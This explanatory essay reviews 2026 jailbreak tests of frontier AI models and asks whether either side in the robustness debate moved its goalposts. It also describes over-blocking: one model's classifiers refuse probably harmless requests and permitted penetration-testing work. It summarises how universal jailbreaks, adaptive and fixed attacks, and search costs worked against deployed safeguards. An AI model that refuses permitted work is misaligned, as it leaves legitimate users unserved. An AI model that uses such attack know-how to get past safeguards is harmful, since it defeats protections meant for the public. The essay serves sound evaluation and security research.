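FAR.AI bought ordinary access to each model through its developer's programming interface. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team combined known techniques into 1,500 fixed attacks. The combinations were random for 1,000 of them, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. Apart from scripted follow-up messages, the attacks did not change in response to a model's answers. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

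Against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the chosen ones were universal. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal attack by random search would cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found no universal attacks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the $58 attack worked on Grok "across every domain we tested", which goes beyond the technical report. In the report, an attack needs to be universal in only one domain to count, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology. The announcement also puts the cost of an attack in cyber, Grok's weakest domain, at $24. The report's fuller estimate is $206, which allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that one works. Both figures are low,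 and the models rank the same under either method.

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence instead measured how many individual requests an automated attacker could get answered. Its study first appeared on 15 June as *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). The revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), covers 7,826 harmful requests, from insults and copyright infringement to malware. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. Across the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full on every model, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 5.76% against Opus 4.8.

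### The tests side by side

The table compares the tests on each slot of the claim form: the system (F), the usefulness requirement (U), the attacker's knowledge (K), permitted inputs (A), budget (B), success criterion (S), required rate (r) and date (T). "N.d." means the developer's published account does not disclose the information.

| Test | F | U | K | A | B | S | r | T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
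| Amazon | Fable 5, original safeguards | n.d. | n.d. | Prompts; limits n.d. | n.d. | Model finds software flaws it should not look for | One case is enough | By 12 June | Succeeded |
| Testers before Fable 5's launch | Fable 5, original safeguards | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. | Thousands of hours in total | Universal cyber jailbreak | "Wide range" of abilities; figure n.d. | By 12 June | None found |
| AISI | GPT-5.6, several versions before launch | n.d. | Monitor's reasoning, policy, classifier verdicts | Includes long tasks; limits n.d. | Often hours per jailbreak; total n.d. | Universal cyber jailbreak | n.d. | By 9 July | Found in every round |
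| FAR.AI | Four public systems | Not measured | Ordinary access | Fixed attacks, chat only | 1,500 attacks per model | Universal jailbreak in at least one domain | 75% of requests | Weeks of 29 June and 13 July | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held; Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke |
| Franco | Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, through a hosted gateway | Not measured | Outputs only | Any text, including adaptive attacks | A limited automated search per request | One harmful answer | None set | Fable 5 by 15 June | 2.72% and 5.76% of attempts |

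The U column has the fewest entries, even though both developers had made their models less useful to make them more secure. OpenAI says its new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones and cause friction for ordinary users. A test that sends only harmful requests rewards the extra blocking without counting that friction against the developer.

### Disagreements that disappear

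Amazon's and FAR.AI's results are compatible because one narrow jailbreak satisfies Amazon's criterion, while FAR.AI required a single method to work on three-quarters of a domain.

The strongest attack in Franco's study succeeded on only 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. That is reliable enough for an attacker who would accept any harmful answer, but one who needs the answer to a particular question would usually fail, at least with one search per question. Franco's conclusion that even the best models "remain reliably breakable" therefore contradicts FAR.AI less than it seems to.

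The two studies also agree on fixed attacks, which both tested. Franco's fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5 17 times in 46,956 attempts, and nearly all of the other successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Their finding that Fable 5 resisted attack therefore doesn't cover the kind that worked best on it in Franco's study.

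AISI's and FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5.6 differed in several ways at once. AISI's testers could see inside the safeguards and revise their attacks, and they examined long tasks as well as answers. Because of these differences, the two results are compatible, but nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

### What patches may explain

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had fixed everything AISI reported, so those fixes may explain some of the disagreement. Stanislav Fort, who co-wrote the image defence that tailored attacks later broke, told Forlini and Kahn (2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*) that patching closes the specific attacks but "not the category as a whole".

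The results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, slightly support Fort's view. The Decoder reported that AISI had found a universal cyber jailbreak of that model too, and FAR.AI again found none. Patches could also explain this case, but the simpler explanation for both is that FAR.AI ran an easier test. FAR.AI calls its test a minimal standard, so it would probably not object to that explanation.

Fable 5 also changed between tests. Amazon attacked the original safeguards, and Franco probably did too, judging by the date of the paper's first version. FAR.AI tested the system with the classifier added at the end of June. That classifier targets one kind of cyber request, so it can hardly explain Fable 5's results in chemistry or biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company changed the biology safeguards on 7 August to block far fewer harmless questions.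 The number of biology questions handed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 therefore comes from a version that users can no longer access.

### What remains in dispute

AISI tested both leading models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours, but by 12 June neither AISI nor anyone else had found one for Fable 5. This is the best evidence of a real difference between the two models. It would be much stronger if Anthropic had said how long AISI spent on Fable 5 and what its testers could see.

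The gap between the top and bottom of FAR.AI's leaderboard is more certain, because all four models were tested with the same attacks and judged by the same criterion. Fable 5 also came first and Grok 4.5 last in a separate August ranking by the security company F5 (2026). Some models fail by almost any standard. In May, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skilled attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, 98% to 100% of the time.

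None of these tests shows whether a skilled outsider with ordinary access and several weeks to adapt could find a universal jailbreak of the launched GPT-5.6 Sol or the restored Fable 5. Most people have that threat model in mind when they ask whether a public model is secure.

People also disagreed about how to respond to a jailbreak. The government thought Amazon's finding serious enough to withdraw a model, and Anthropic replied that this standard would halt nearly all new releases. Forlini and Kahn judged the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks at least as severe as Amazon's, yet that model went on sale. Filling the slots can show that the two cases differed in breadth and in the testers' access, but it can't determine how much risk a government should accept.

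### What "held" means when testing stops

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200 on average, though a lucky attacker would pay less. They tested 1,000 random combinations and found no universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a test of that size would find none only about 5% of the time, so the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in a thousand work. They then convert that share into the average cost of a search.

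A share that small can still leave many working attacks. FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations. If one in a thousand were universal, there would be about 100,000 universal attacks, and a random sample of 1,000 combinations would include none of them 37% of the time. The 500 chosen attacks make such a miss less likely. None of them worked on the two strongest models, although 77% were universal in some domain against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks.

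The scoring may also undercount successful attacks. In a hand-labelled sample, the automatic judges missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed the same share for every attack, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. However, a hand check of 200 random responses from GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model found no genuine jailbreaks, so the strong results are unlikely to be due mainly to judging errors.

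The same bound of $14,200 appears wherever the random search found nothing, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The bound applies only to that search method, and another might cost less. The sum is also modest for an organised attacker. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's own search would have cost about 50 times as much.

Jailbreaking can take much more effort than before even while every model remains breakable. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on universal jailbreaks, reported that every system tested had been jailbroken, but that the time needed for some models had grown from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. Someone who cares only whether a jailbreak exists would call those models broken both times, while someone who measures security by the attacker's effort would say they had become about 40 times more secure.

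### What a single public jailbreak shows

One genuine jailbreak refutes the claim that a model has none, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made that claim. Anthropic had said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 eventually, and OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model. A single jailbreak is weak evidence of how often an attack works, how many requests it covers or whether anyone could do harm with the result.

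One researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but may not have done so. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Checking which model answered is harder than it sounds, because when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8.

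A stricter filter also gives attackers more restrictions to bypass. As a safety margin, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It also blocks what Anthropic calls high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a client's system with permission. Anyone who gets Fable 5 to help with such work has jailbroken it by the usual definition, even though a model with looser rules would have given the same help on request. Counting jailbreaks would then make the more cautious model look less secure.

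Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they unlock, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others can obtain them. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding takes users little further than existing tools do. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 unlock many kinds of task, but perhaps others could not easily obtain them, since the testers had privileged access. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a common rating of this sort, modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

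### Results up to December 2026

Newer models have not always been harder to attack. Franco later tested Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, and 8.19% of attempts succeeded, three times the rate for Fable 5. Of the two attacks, the one that makes a single attempt without feedback showed the larger increase, from 0.42% to 7.63%. Franco used a newer attacking model for this round, so a better attacker may explain some of the increase.

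The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt to break a model succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, the November figures were 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 76%, though the real figure is probably lower because requests differ in difficulty.

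On 1 December the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models, which measures something the summer's tests did not. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations and sends each model both harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals, so a model can't come first by refusing everything.

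The index covers attacks less well. One of its five evaluations tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, and Artificial Analysis leaves more sophisticated attacks for later versions. A model can therefore score high and still be vulnerable to the kind of jailbreak that AISI found. The index also tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs downloadable models locally without any. This is realistic, since an attacker can remove the filters from a downloaded model, but a gap in scores between a closed model and an open one may come entirely from the filters.

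## Who has changed the criteria, and when is that legitimate?

Optimists and pessimists about robustness accuse each other of *moving the goalposts*, or changing the success criterion after a result to keep a conclusion. Changing another part of the claim, such as the perturbation set A or the budget B, can serve the same purpose. A pessimist might say that invisible changes will always fool image classifiers, then point to rotated pictures when a classifier resists invisible changes. An optimist might promise a model that nobody can jailbreak and, after someone jailbreaks it, judge the model by how long the jailbreak took.

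Someone's motive for changing a criterion is hard to know, but the date of the change is easier to check. A person who stated the new criterion before the result came in didn't invent it to escape the result. Both criteria must also come from the same person to count as a change. If one researcher's claim from 2014 differs from another's from 2024, the two may just disagree.

### When people may change a theory

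The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he pointed out that supporters can always save a refuted theory by adding an ad hoc assumption or reinterpreting the theory, but that doing so lowers its scientific status. One of his examples was the Marxist theory of history. Its early predictions failed, and in his view its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. He wanted people to settle beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

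Popper did allow some changes. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his earlier book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he accepted a new assumption if it made the theory easier to test. He also let people change their definitions, as long as they treated the result as a new theory and tested it again. He forbade changing a word's meaning without saying so, and such a change is easy to make with "robust" and "vulnerable".

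Imre Lakatos thought this too strict, because scientists rarely give up a theory when an observation contradicts it. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) proposed judging a whole series of revised theories. The series is progressive if each revision predicts something new and observations confirm some of those predictions, and degenerating otherwise. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the example of a planet that strays from its expected path. A Newtonian may suppose that an unknown planet is pulling on it, which is a good revision because astronomers can calculate where to look. Lakatos added that sticking to a degenerating theory isn't dishonest as long as its supporters keep its record public.

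### Nine defences judged by their own claims

The record is clearest for individual defences, because their inventors stated what the attacker could do. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood an attacker with full knowledge, and none offered a mathematical certificate. Seven of the methods worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, and only these failed, six completely and one partly. The table compares five of the nine claims with what was left after the new attacks. The changes the attacker was allowed to make differ between rows.

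| Defence | Pictures | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming the picture first | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves each picture towards a more typical one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes brightness, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
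| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The thermometer network did worse than one with ordinary adversarial training alone, which held at 47%.

Athalye and colleagues, the critics in this case, kept to the limits set in each defence's paper. For two defences that use randomness, they also tried a criterion that made their attacks harder, counting an attack as successful only if the network got the picture wrong ten times out of ten. One defence still failed every time, and the other's accuracy stayed below 10%.

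Seven failures in nine is not the failure rate of all defences, because the study left out two papers with certificates and one that only claimed to resist attackers who couldn't see inside the model. One of the seven failures was a method for detecting attacked images. Its inventors didn't offer it as a defence, but they argued that it was hard to evade.

After corresponding with the inventors of the picture transformations, Athalye and colleagues noted in a footnote to the study that the defence might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it rebuilds the picture. Popper's rule would allow a retreat to this position, but it is a new claim about a less informed attacker, so it needs its own test and doesn't restore the 60% figure.

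Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences. Between the two studies, Carlini gave a 2019 keynote talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which he went through the defences conference by conference, marked one after another "broken", and asked whether the field had made any progress. This record is strong evidence that inventors' own tests were unreliable, but much weaker evidence that no defence can work, because adversarial training survived the same scrutiny.

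### Have the pessimists widened the target?

Critics most often accuse pessimists of starting with small pixel changes, moving on to any image at all, and then turning to jailbreaks. The dates mostly don't support this charge. When Gilmer and colleagues argued in July 2018 that real attackers don't keep to small changes, the best CIFAR-10 defence still failed on more than half of the test pictures, and today's best still fails on about a quarter. The claim that small changes fool image classifiers was true in 2018 and is still true, so nobody needed new criteria to defend it. Security researchers had also used other limits from the beginning. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues evaded malware detectors by adding keywords to files, and it didn't matter whether a person could see the difference.

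The charge has more support in the case of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. By 2017 Madry and colleagues had trained a network that resisted large pixel changes on nearly nine digits in ten. Gilmer and colleagues then cut its accuracy to 0% with a different kind of change, so critics did broaden the criteria after a partial success. But the objection was already on record, because in February 2018 Athalye and colleagues had cited work from 2017 showing that this kind of training gives only limited protection under other measures of distance. Lakatos would have called the objection progressive, because it also led to a risky prediction that such networks would fail on changes they hadn't trained on.

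The general conclusion is harder to defend. If someone keeps enlarging A and repeating that every useful model is vulnerable, the claim rules out far less than it did at first.

Jailbreaks involve a different kind of model and a different kind of failure, so they call for a new claim. Here too, researchers allowed unlimited inputs from early on. In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, let people attacking a language-model system write any text they liked. The team took the idea from a 2018 paper on images by Tom Brown and colleagues. Still, anyone who predicted in 2015 that small changes would always fool image classifiers can't count a jailbreak as a success for that prediction.

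The other charge is that pessimists used to say a model "can be broken" and now say that experts can break it with some time and effort. Whether that shift is legitimate depends on what the person said before. Athalye and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it makes no sense to restrict the attacker's computing power artificially, and that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. A critic who has held that view since 2018 can call a model broken after seven hours of expert work without changing criteria. But if a critic said that anybody could break any model in minutes, that claim is now false of some systems, and replacing "anybody" with "experts" without admitting the error would be an illegitimate way to save it.

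The 2018 rule makes sense when the difference in effort is ten seconds, which any attacker can spare, but if it were applied to every difference in effort, it would count even good encryption as broken.

### Have the optimists lowered the bar?

Early researchers on defences mostly tried to build a network that would resist attack by itself. Companies now surround a language model with filters and monitors and report how the whole system performs. This changes F, the thing the claim is about, and the change followed a failure. Rando and colleagues attribute the growing reliance on such systems to the difficulty of getting robust guarantees.

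The idea of combining defences predates the switch. Athalye and colleagues cite a 2017 study of image classifiers which found that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part. That result may not carry over to language models, where the combined defences do different jobs. OpenAI reported a 0% success rate for its best universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 with the safeguards on, which is good evidence about the service it sells. Citing that figure as evidence that the model itself is robust would be a rescue, because the same jailbreak worked on most of the tasks when blocking was off.

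Optimists have also moved from worst-case security towards average failure rates and the resources an attack requires. Redwood Research's 2022 project is a useful example because the team wrote down its goal, the proxy measures it used, and later its own verdict.

### From "never" to "twice as long"

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) originally aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never described an injury. They took a language model that continues fan-fiction stories by one sentence and added a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. They set the classifier so cautiously that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked the accepted continuations almost as much as unfiltered ones, so the system remained useful.

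The team then hired people to attack the classifier. The attackers wrote injurious sentences that the classifier accepted, another language model paraphrased these to produce more, and the team retrained the classifier on the results. In the last round, the attackers had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

Of 100,033 randomly drawn continuations, 2,447 described an injury, or about one in 41. The final classifier let through only two of these. It also rejected some harmless continuations, so about one in 37,000 of those it accepted described an injury, a rate roughly 900 times lower than without the classifier. The average time people needed to find a new failure about doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

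Random failures became 900 times rarer and deliberate ones twice as hard to find, but these figures have different baselines. The first compares the filter with no filter, while the second compares the retrained filter with the original one. The original filter also missed two injuries out of 2,447, so the adversarial training had no measurable effect on random failures, though with counts this small a modest effect could have gone undetected. Nobody timed attacks on the unfiltered generator, so the filter's total effect on an attacker's effort is unknown.

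The finished system still looks very different on the two measures. Its failure rate of one in 37,000 sounds close to safe, but a contractor with no special tools could find a failure in under an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues said that "never" might be out of reach and that very low failure rates are hard to measure. They proposed measuring the failure rate on examples written by attackers and the difficulty of finding a new failure instead. They didn't hide this change of criterion in the paper, but the project's first announcement made the results sound better than they were.

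Redwood Research corrected this itself in September 2022, when *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* admitted that the team "fell well short" of its target and that the announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a team member had spent about 40 minutes building a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the attackers' examples.

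For future work, Redwood Research suggested counting an injury only if the text describes it vividly, so that a weak model would rarely fail just because it had misread a sentence. This makes the target easier after a failure, but it meets Popper's standard because Redwood recorded the old target as missed and offered the new definition for a new project. The team also warned against reading too much into the failure, since its own training choices might explain it, so the result gives pessimists little support.

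### Has worst-case security improved?

The dispute of 2025 and 2026 is over whether language models have become more secure at all. Rando and colleagues published a position paper in February 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* and retitled it *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* for ICML 2026. The change shifted the title's focus from the difficulty of the problems to results.

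The new title is riskier, since one clear advance would refute it, whereas rescuing a claim would make it safer. But the paper's argument supports a milder claim. In the abstract, Rando and colleagues warn only that another decade of work "may be" failing to produce meaningful progress. In the text, they allow that newer models might generally be harder to attack, and say that worst-case security has "barely improved". They also argue that researchers can't evaluate defences reliably, which, if true, would make it hard for anyone to establish that progress has been zero.

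Some people say that progress is already visible because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues answer that fewer failures on average is not the same as security against the worst attack, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. Others say that layers of safeguards may make failure unlikely enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test secret, complicated systems, so some of the apparent security may come from obscurity.

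A third view is that researchers have moved on to more realistic problems. If so, a high success rate for today's jailbreaks is weak evidence about progress, because nobody was attempting the same task ten years ago.

Much of this disagreement comes from how each side measures the worst case. For image classifiers, robust accuracy is a matter of degree, so it can be used to track progress in networks that are still far from perfect. For language models, Rando and colleagues point out that most can still produce harmful answers under attack. That remains true of a model until its last jailbreak is gone, so anyone using this measure will almost automatically find no progress in a model that is not yet perfect.

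The best-defended models have improved if the attacker's effort counts, since testers now need hours to jailbreak some systems that once took minutes, but nobody has demonstrated an improvement if only the absence of any jailbreak counts. Carlini, who co-wrote the Rando paper, had drawn a similar distinction well before the dispute, so he didn't invent it to explain away the newer models. His *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) listed robustness to worst-case attacks and robustness to practical attacks as separate goals.

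A graded measure would help, and other researchers have asked for one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025), a position paper from the same month as Rando and colleagues' first version, calls for splitting the problem into smaller parts that researchers can measure, reproduce and compare. This would narrow the criteria for language models, much as limiting attacks to small pixel changes did for images. That seems legitimate if researchers say they have narrowed the criteria and don't present success on a narrow problem as proof that a deployed model is safe.

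### Telling a revision from a rescue

Four questions sort out most cases:

1. Did the same person state the new criterion before the result came in?
2. Do they say plainly whether the old claim failed?
3. Does the new claim rule out some result that could still happen?
4. Do they apply the new criterion to results they like as well as to results they dislike?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the charge is normally unfounded, unless the person had stated several criteria and is now choosing the one that suits them. A late change can still be fair if the answers to the other three questions are yes. Redwood's team redefined injury after the failure, but they conceded that they had missed the old target and proposed a task that a future system could fail.

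A pessimist fails the third question by replying, when a model survives testing, that somebody will break it eventually, without giving a date or a budget. Popper set a similar rule in *Falsifiability*, letting scientists disregard a mere appeal to derivations that someone might discover later. A company fails the fourth question if it calls seven hours of resistance "security" in its own model and "a jailbreak" in a rival's.

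## Which predictions about robustness could be scored, and how did they do?

Very few people have attached both a number and a date to a prediction about robustness. The clearest case is from 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict progress in AI. In *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), Steinhardt described six questions, two on geopolitics and four on AI capabilities.

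The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each of the four questions about abilities concerned a benchmark, a standard test with a published score. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They gave probability distributions, which show both what they expected and how sure they were. The $5,000 prize for each benchmark was split across four dates and 60 to 70 people, so the average payout was only about $20 per person per date.

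| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Classifying small pictures under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only score to fall short of the forecast. The best network's score rose from 44% in 2017 to 65.87% in October 2020, or about seven points a year. At that pace, the record would have reached 78% by June 2022. The forecast was lower than that, so the forecasters already expected progress to slow, but the record rose by less than one point in those 20 months.

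Still, this error was smaller than those for MATH and MMLU, where the results fell outside the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% probability. The CIFAR-10 result fell inside that range, though towards the edge. Hypermind's software sometimes kept forecasters from spreading their probabilities as widely as they wanted, so the range they had in mind may have been wider.

### The later dates

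In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts. The robustness record did not reach the level forecast for June 2022 until 2023, when a network trained on synthetic images achieved 70.69%.

Anyone scoring a forecast for June 2025 would first have to choose among three results: RobustBench's top entry at 73.71%, Wu and colleagues' own figure of 74.97%, and the 75.28% that MeanSparse scored before a better attack lowered it. These differ by up to 1.6 points, about two-fifths of the forecasters' error in 2022. For MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt counted the highest score that anyone had "credibly claimed", and a judge using that rule here would have to decide which of these claims were credible.

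The language benchmarks had similar problems. The 50.3% on MATH was published on the day the first forecasts were due, so a deadline one day earlier would have produced a very different result. A year later, readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether a score of 84.3% should count, because the model had used a tool that runs code, while human contestants may not use calculators.

### How to reward an honest forecast

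Platforms like Hypermind typically pay people according to a *proper scoring rule*, one under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe. A common example is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-o)^2,$$

and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that someone will publish a universal jailbreak of a certain model by December. Reporting 70% will score 0.09 if the jailbreak appears and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. Reporting 100% scores 0 if the jailbreak appears but 1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.30. Exaggerating therefore makes the expected score worse. In general, someone who believes $q$ and reports $p$ expects

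$$q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $p=q$.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were simply the distance between $p$ and $o$, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for answering 70% and 0.30 for answering 100%, so the rule would reward overstating confidence. For a numerical question such as robust accuracy, a scorer can ask whether the result will exceed 60%, 61%, 62% and so on, and add up the Brier scores.

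A forecaster's average score means little without many scored predictions, and hardly any scored predictions have been about robustness. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, analysed the forecasts of Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Of the 111 questions about AI in the analysis, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Newer surveys have mostly covered topics other than robustness. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey with five benchmark questions, none of them about adversarial robustness.

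### What the contest says about inevitability

Hypermind's forecasters predicted how fast robust accuracy would rise, but not its upper limit. A robust accuracy of 66.6%, 70.4% or even 99% would not have counted against the belief that an attack will always exist.

Steinhardt found it somewhat worrying that abilities had advanced faster than expected and robustness more slowly. The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence on robustness comes from one benchmark on one date, and the record on that benchmark rose by about four points in the following year. The pattern may also reflect the choice of forecasters. After the second round, Steinhardt ranked Hypermind's forecasters last, behind Metaculus, Steinhardt's own forecasts, and both the AI experts and the generalists in another tournament.

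In 2022, partly on the basis of hallway conversations, Steinhardt thought experts were even worse than the forecasters at predicting AI progress. When experts wrote down numbers the next year, they did fairly well, and Steinhardt concluded that their formal predictions deserve more trust than their informal remarks. Most of the pessimistic predictions about robustness have been informal.

### Grading the pessimists

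Gleave and McLean's 2023 essay for FAR.AI, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

They also defined "solved" to mean that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. Robustness could count as solved even if an attacker can still trick a system into giving up 10% more in every trade, or briefly divert most of its resources, as long as the damage isn't permanent and the attacker eventually runs out of tricks. In the claim form, this is a fairly lenient harm condition in slot S.

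They support the 35% by arguing that better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders, so the balance between them may never change, and that human intelligence doesn't prevent manipulation, since cults have taken people's money, freedom and lives. Their reasons for optimism are that transformative AI would give companies far more reason to pay for robustness and might do much of the research itself. Defenders can also gain the advantage, as they have in cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries, but AES, the standard that governments adopted in 2001, still holds.

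Carlini (2022) used the same cipher to make the opposite point. According to Carlini's slides, cryptographers got from their early work to AES in under six years, whereas researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences "broken by undergrads" after more than six. Carlini denied that this meant there had been no progress, and gave no date by which the situation should change. The history of cryptography supports a wait of years or of centuries, depending on the starting point chosen, so it can't supply a date T.

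Only part of Gleave and McLean's forecast can be scored. Their 20% chance that robustness is solved before AI transforms the world will get a Brier score of 0.64 if that happens and 0.04 if transformative AI comes first (lower is better). Scoring it will require agreement on when AI became transformative. The split between 45% and 35% is much harder to score, because one of those figures is the chance that robustness is never solved, which a solution could disprove but no amount of waiting could confirm.

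The essay also makes some less prominent predictions that are easier to score. Gleave and McLean told readers who expect transformative AI soon that it was unlikely anyone would solve robustness in the next decade. A judge could use their definition of "solved" to settle this in March 2033, but computing a score would require replacing "unlikely" with a number. They also thought it would be surprising if the systems of 2040 fell to attacks from around 2020, but very plausible that newer attacks would work. The first claim is easy to check by replaying the old attacks. The second is compatible with any result, since something very plausible may still not happen.

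Two of their general statements fare worse:

- They guessed that all current systems doing non-trivial work were "exploitable by a moderately resourced adversary". This at least has a budget, and one system that survived such an adversary would refute it. But they gave no figure for "moderately", so a believer could always reply that the attacker had too little money.
- They divided defences into those that attackers had broken and those that "have not yet attracted concerted effort to break them". A defence that survives automatically falls into the second group unless somebody specifies beforehand how much effort is enough.

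Neither is unreasonable as a summary of the field in 2023. As predictions, though, both would survive almost any result.

Journalists and companies often leave out even more. In June 2026, while Fable 5 was unavailable, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Axios article that said "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible". The word "perfect" makes the statement nearly trivial, and "may" removes any remaining chance of proving it wrong. The developer who wrote in 2026 that prompt injection "cannot be fully solved" was bolder, but "fully" also makes that claim nearly trivial, and the post gave no budget or success rate.

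FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes the line "Every frontier AI model has a price to break". Mentioning a price is an improvement because it brings in the budget B. But the line sets no upper limit, so a $14,200 search that fails to break a model wouldn't refute it, since the price may be higher. The estimates for particular models are far better predictions because other testers can check them. For example, they can repeat the random search on Grok 4.5 to see whether finding a universal jailbreak costs about $58 on average.

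Anthropic expected people to eventually find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Finding one would confirm the prediction, since it specifies the model and the kind of attack. But it has no deadline, so continued failure to find one could never refute it.

The most precise pessimistic prediction is the plateau near 90% in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws for image classifiers. It has no deadline, but reaching 80% by the same method with a tenth of the computation their formula requires would show that the formula is wrong. Its weakness is that beating the plateau with a different method wouldn't refute it.

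### Grading the optimists

Some people had hoped that AI systems would become robust simply by becoming more capable. Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2022 on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program.

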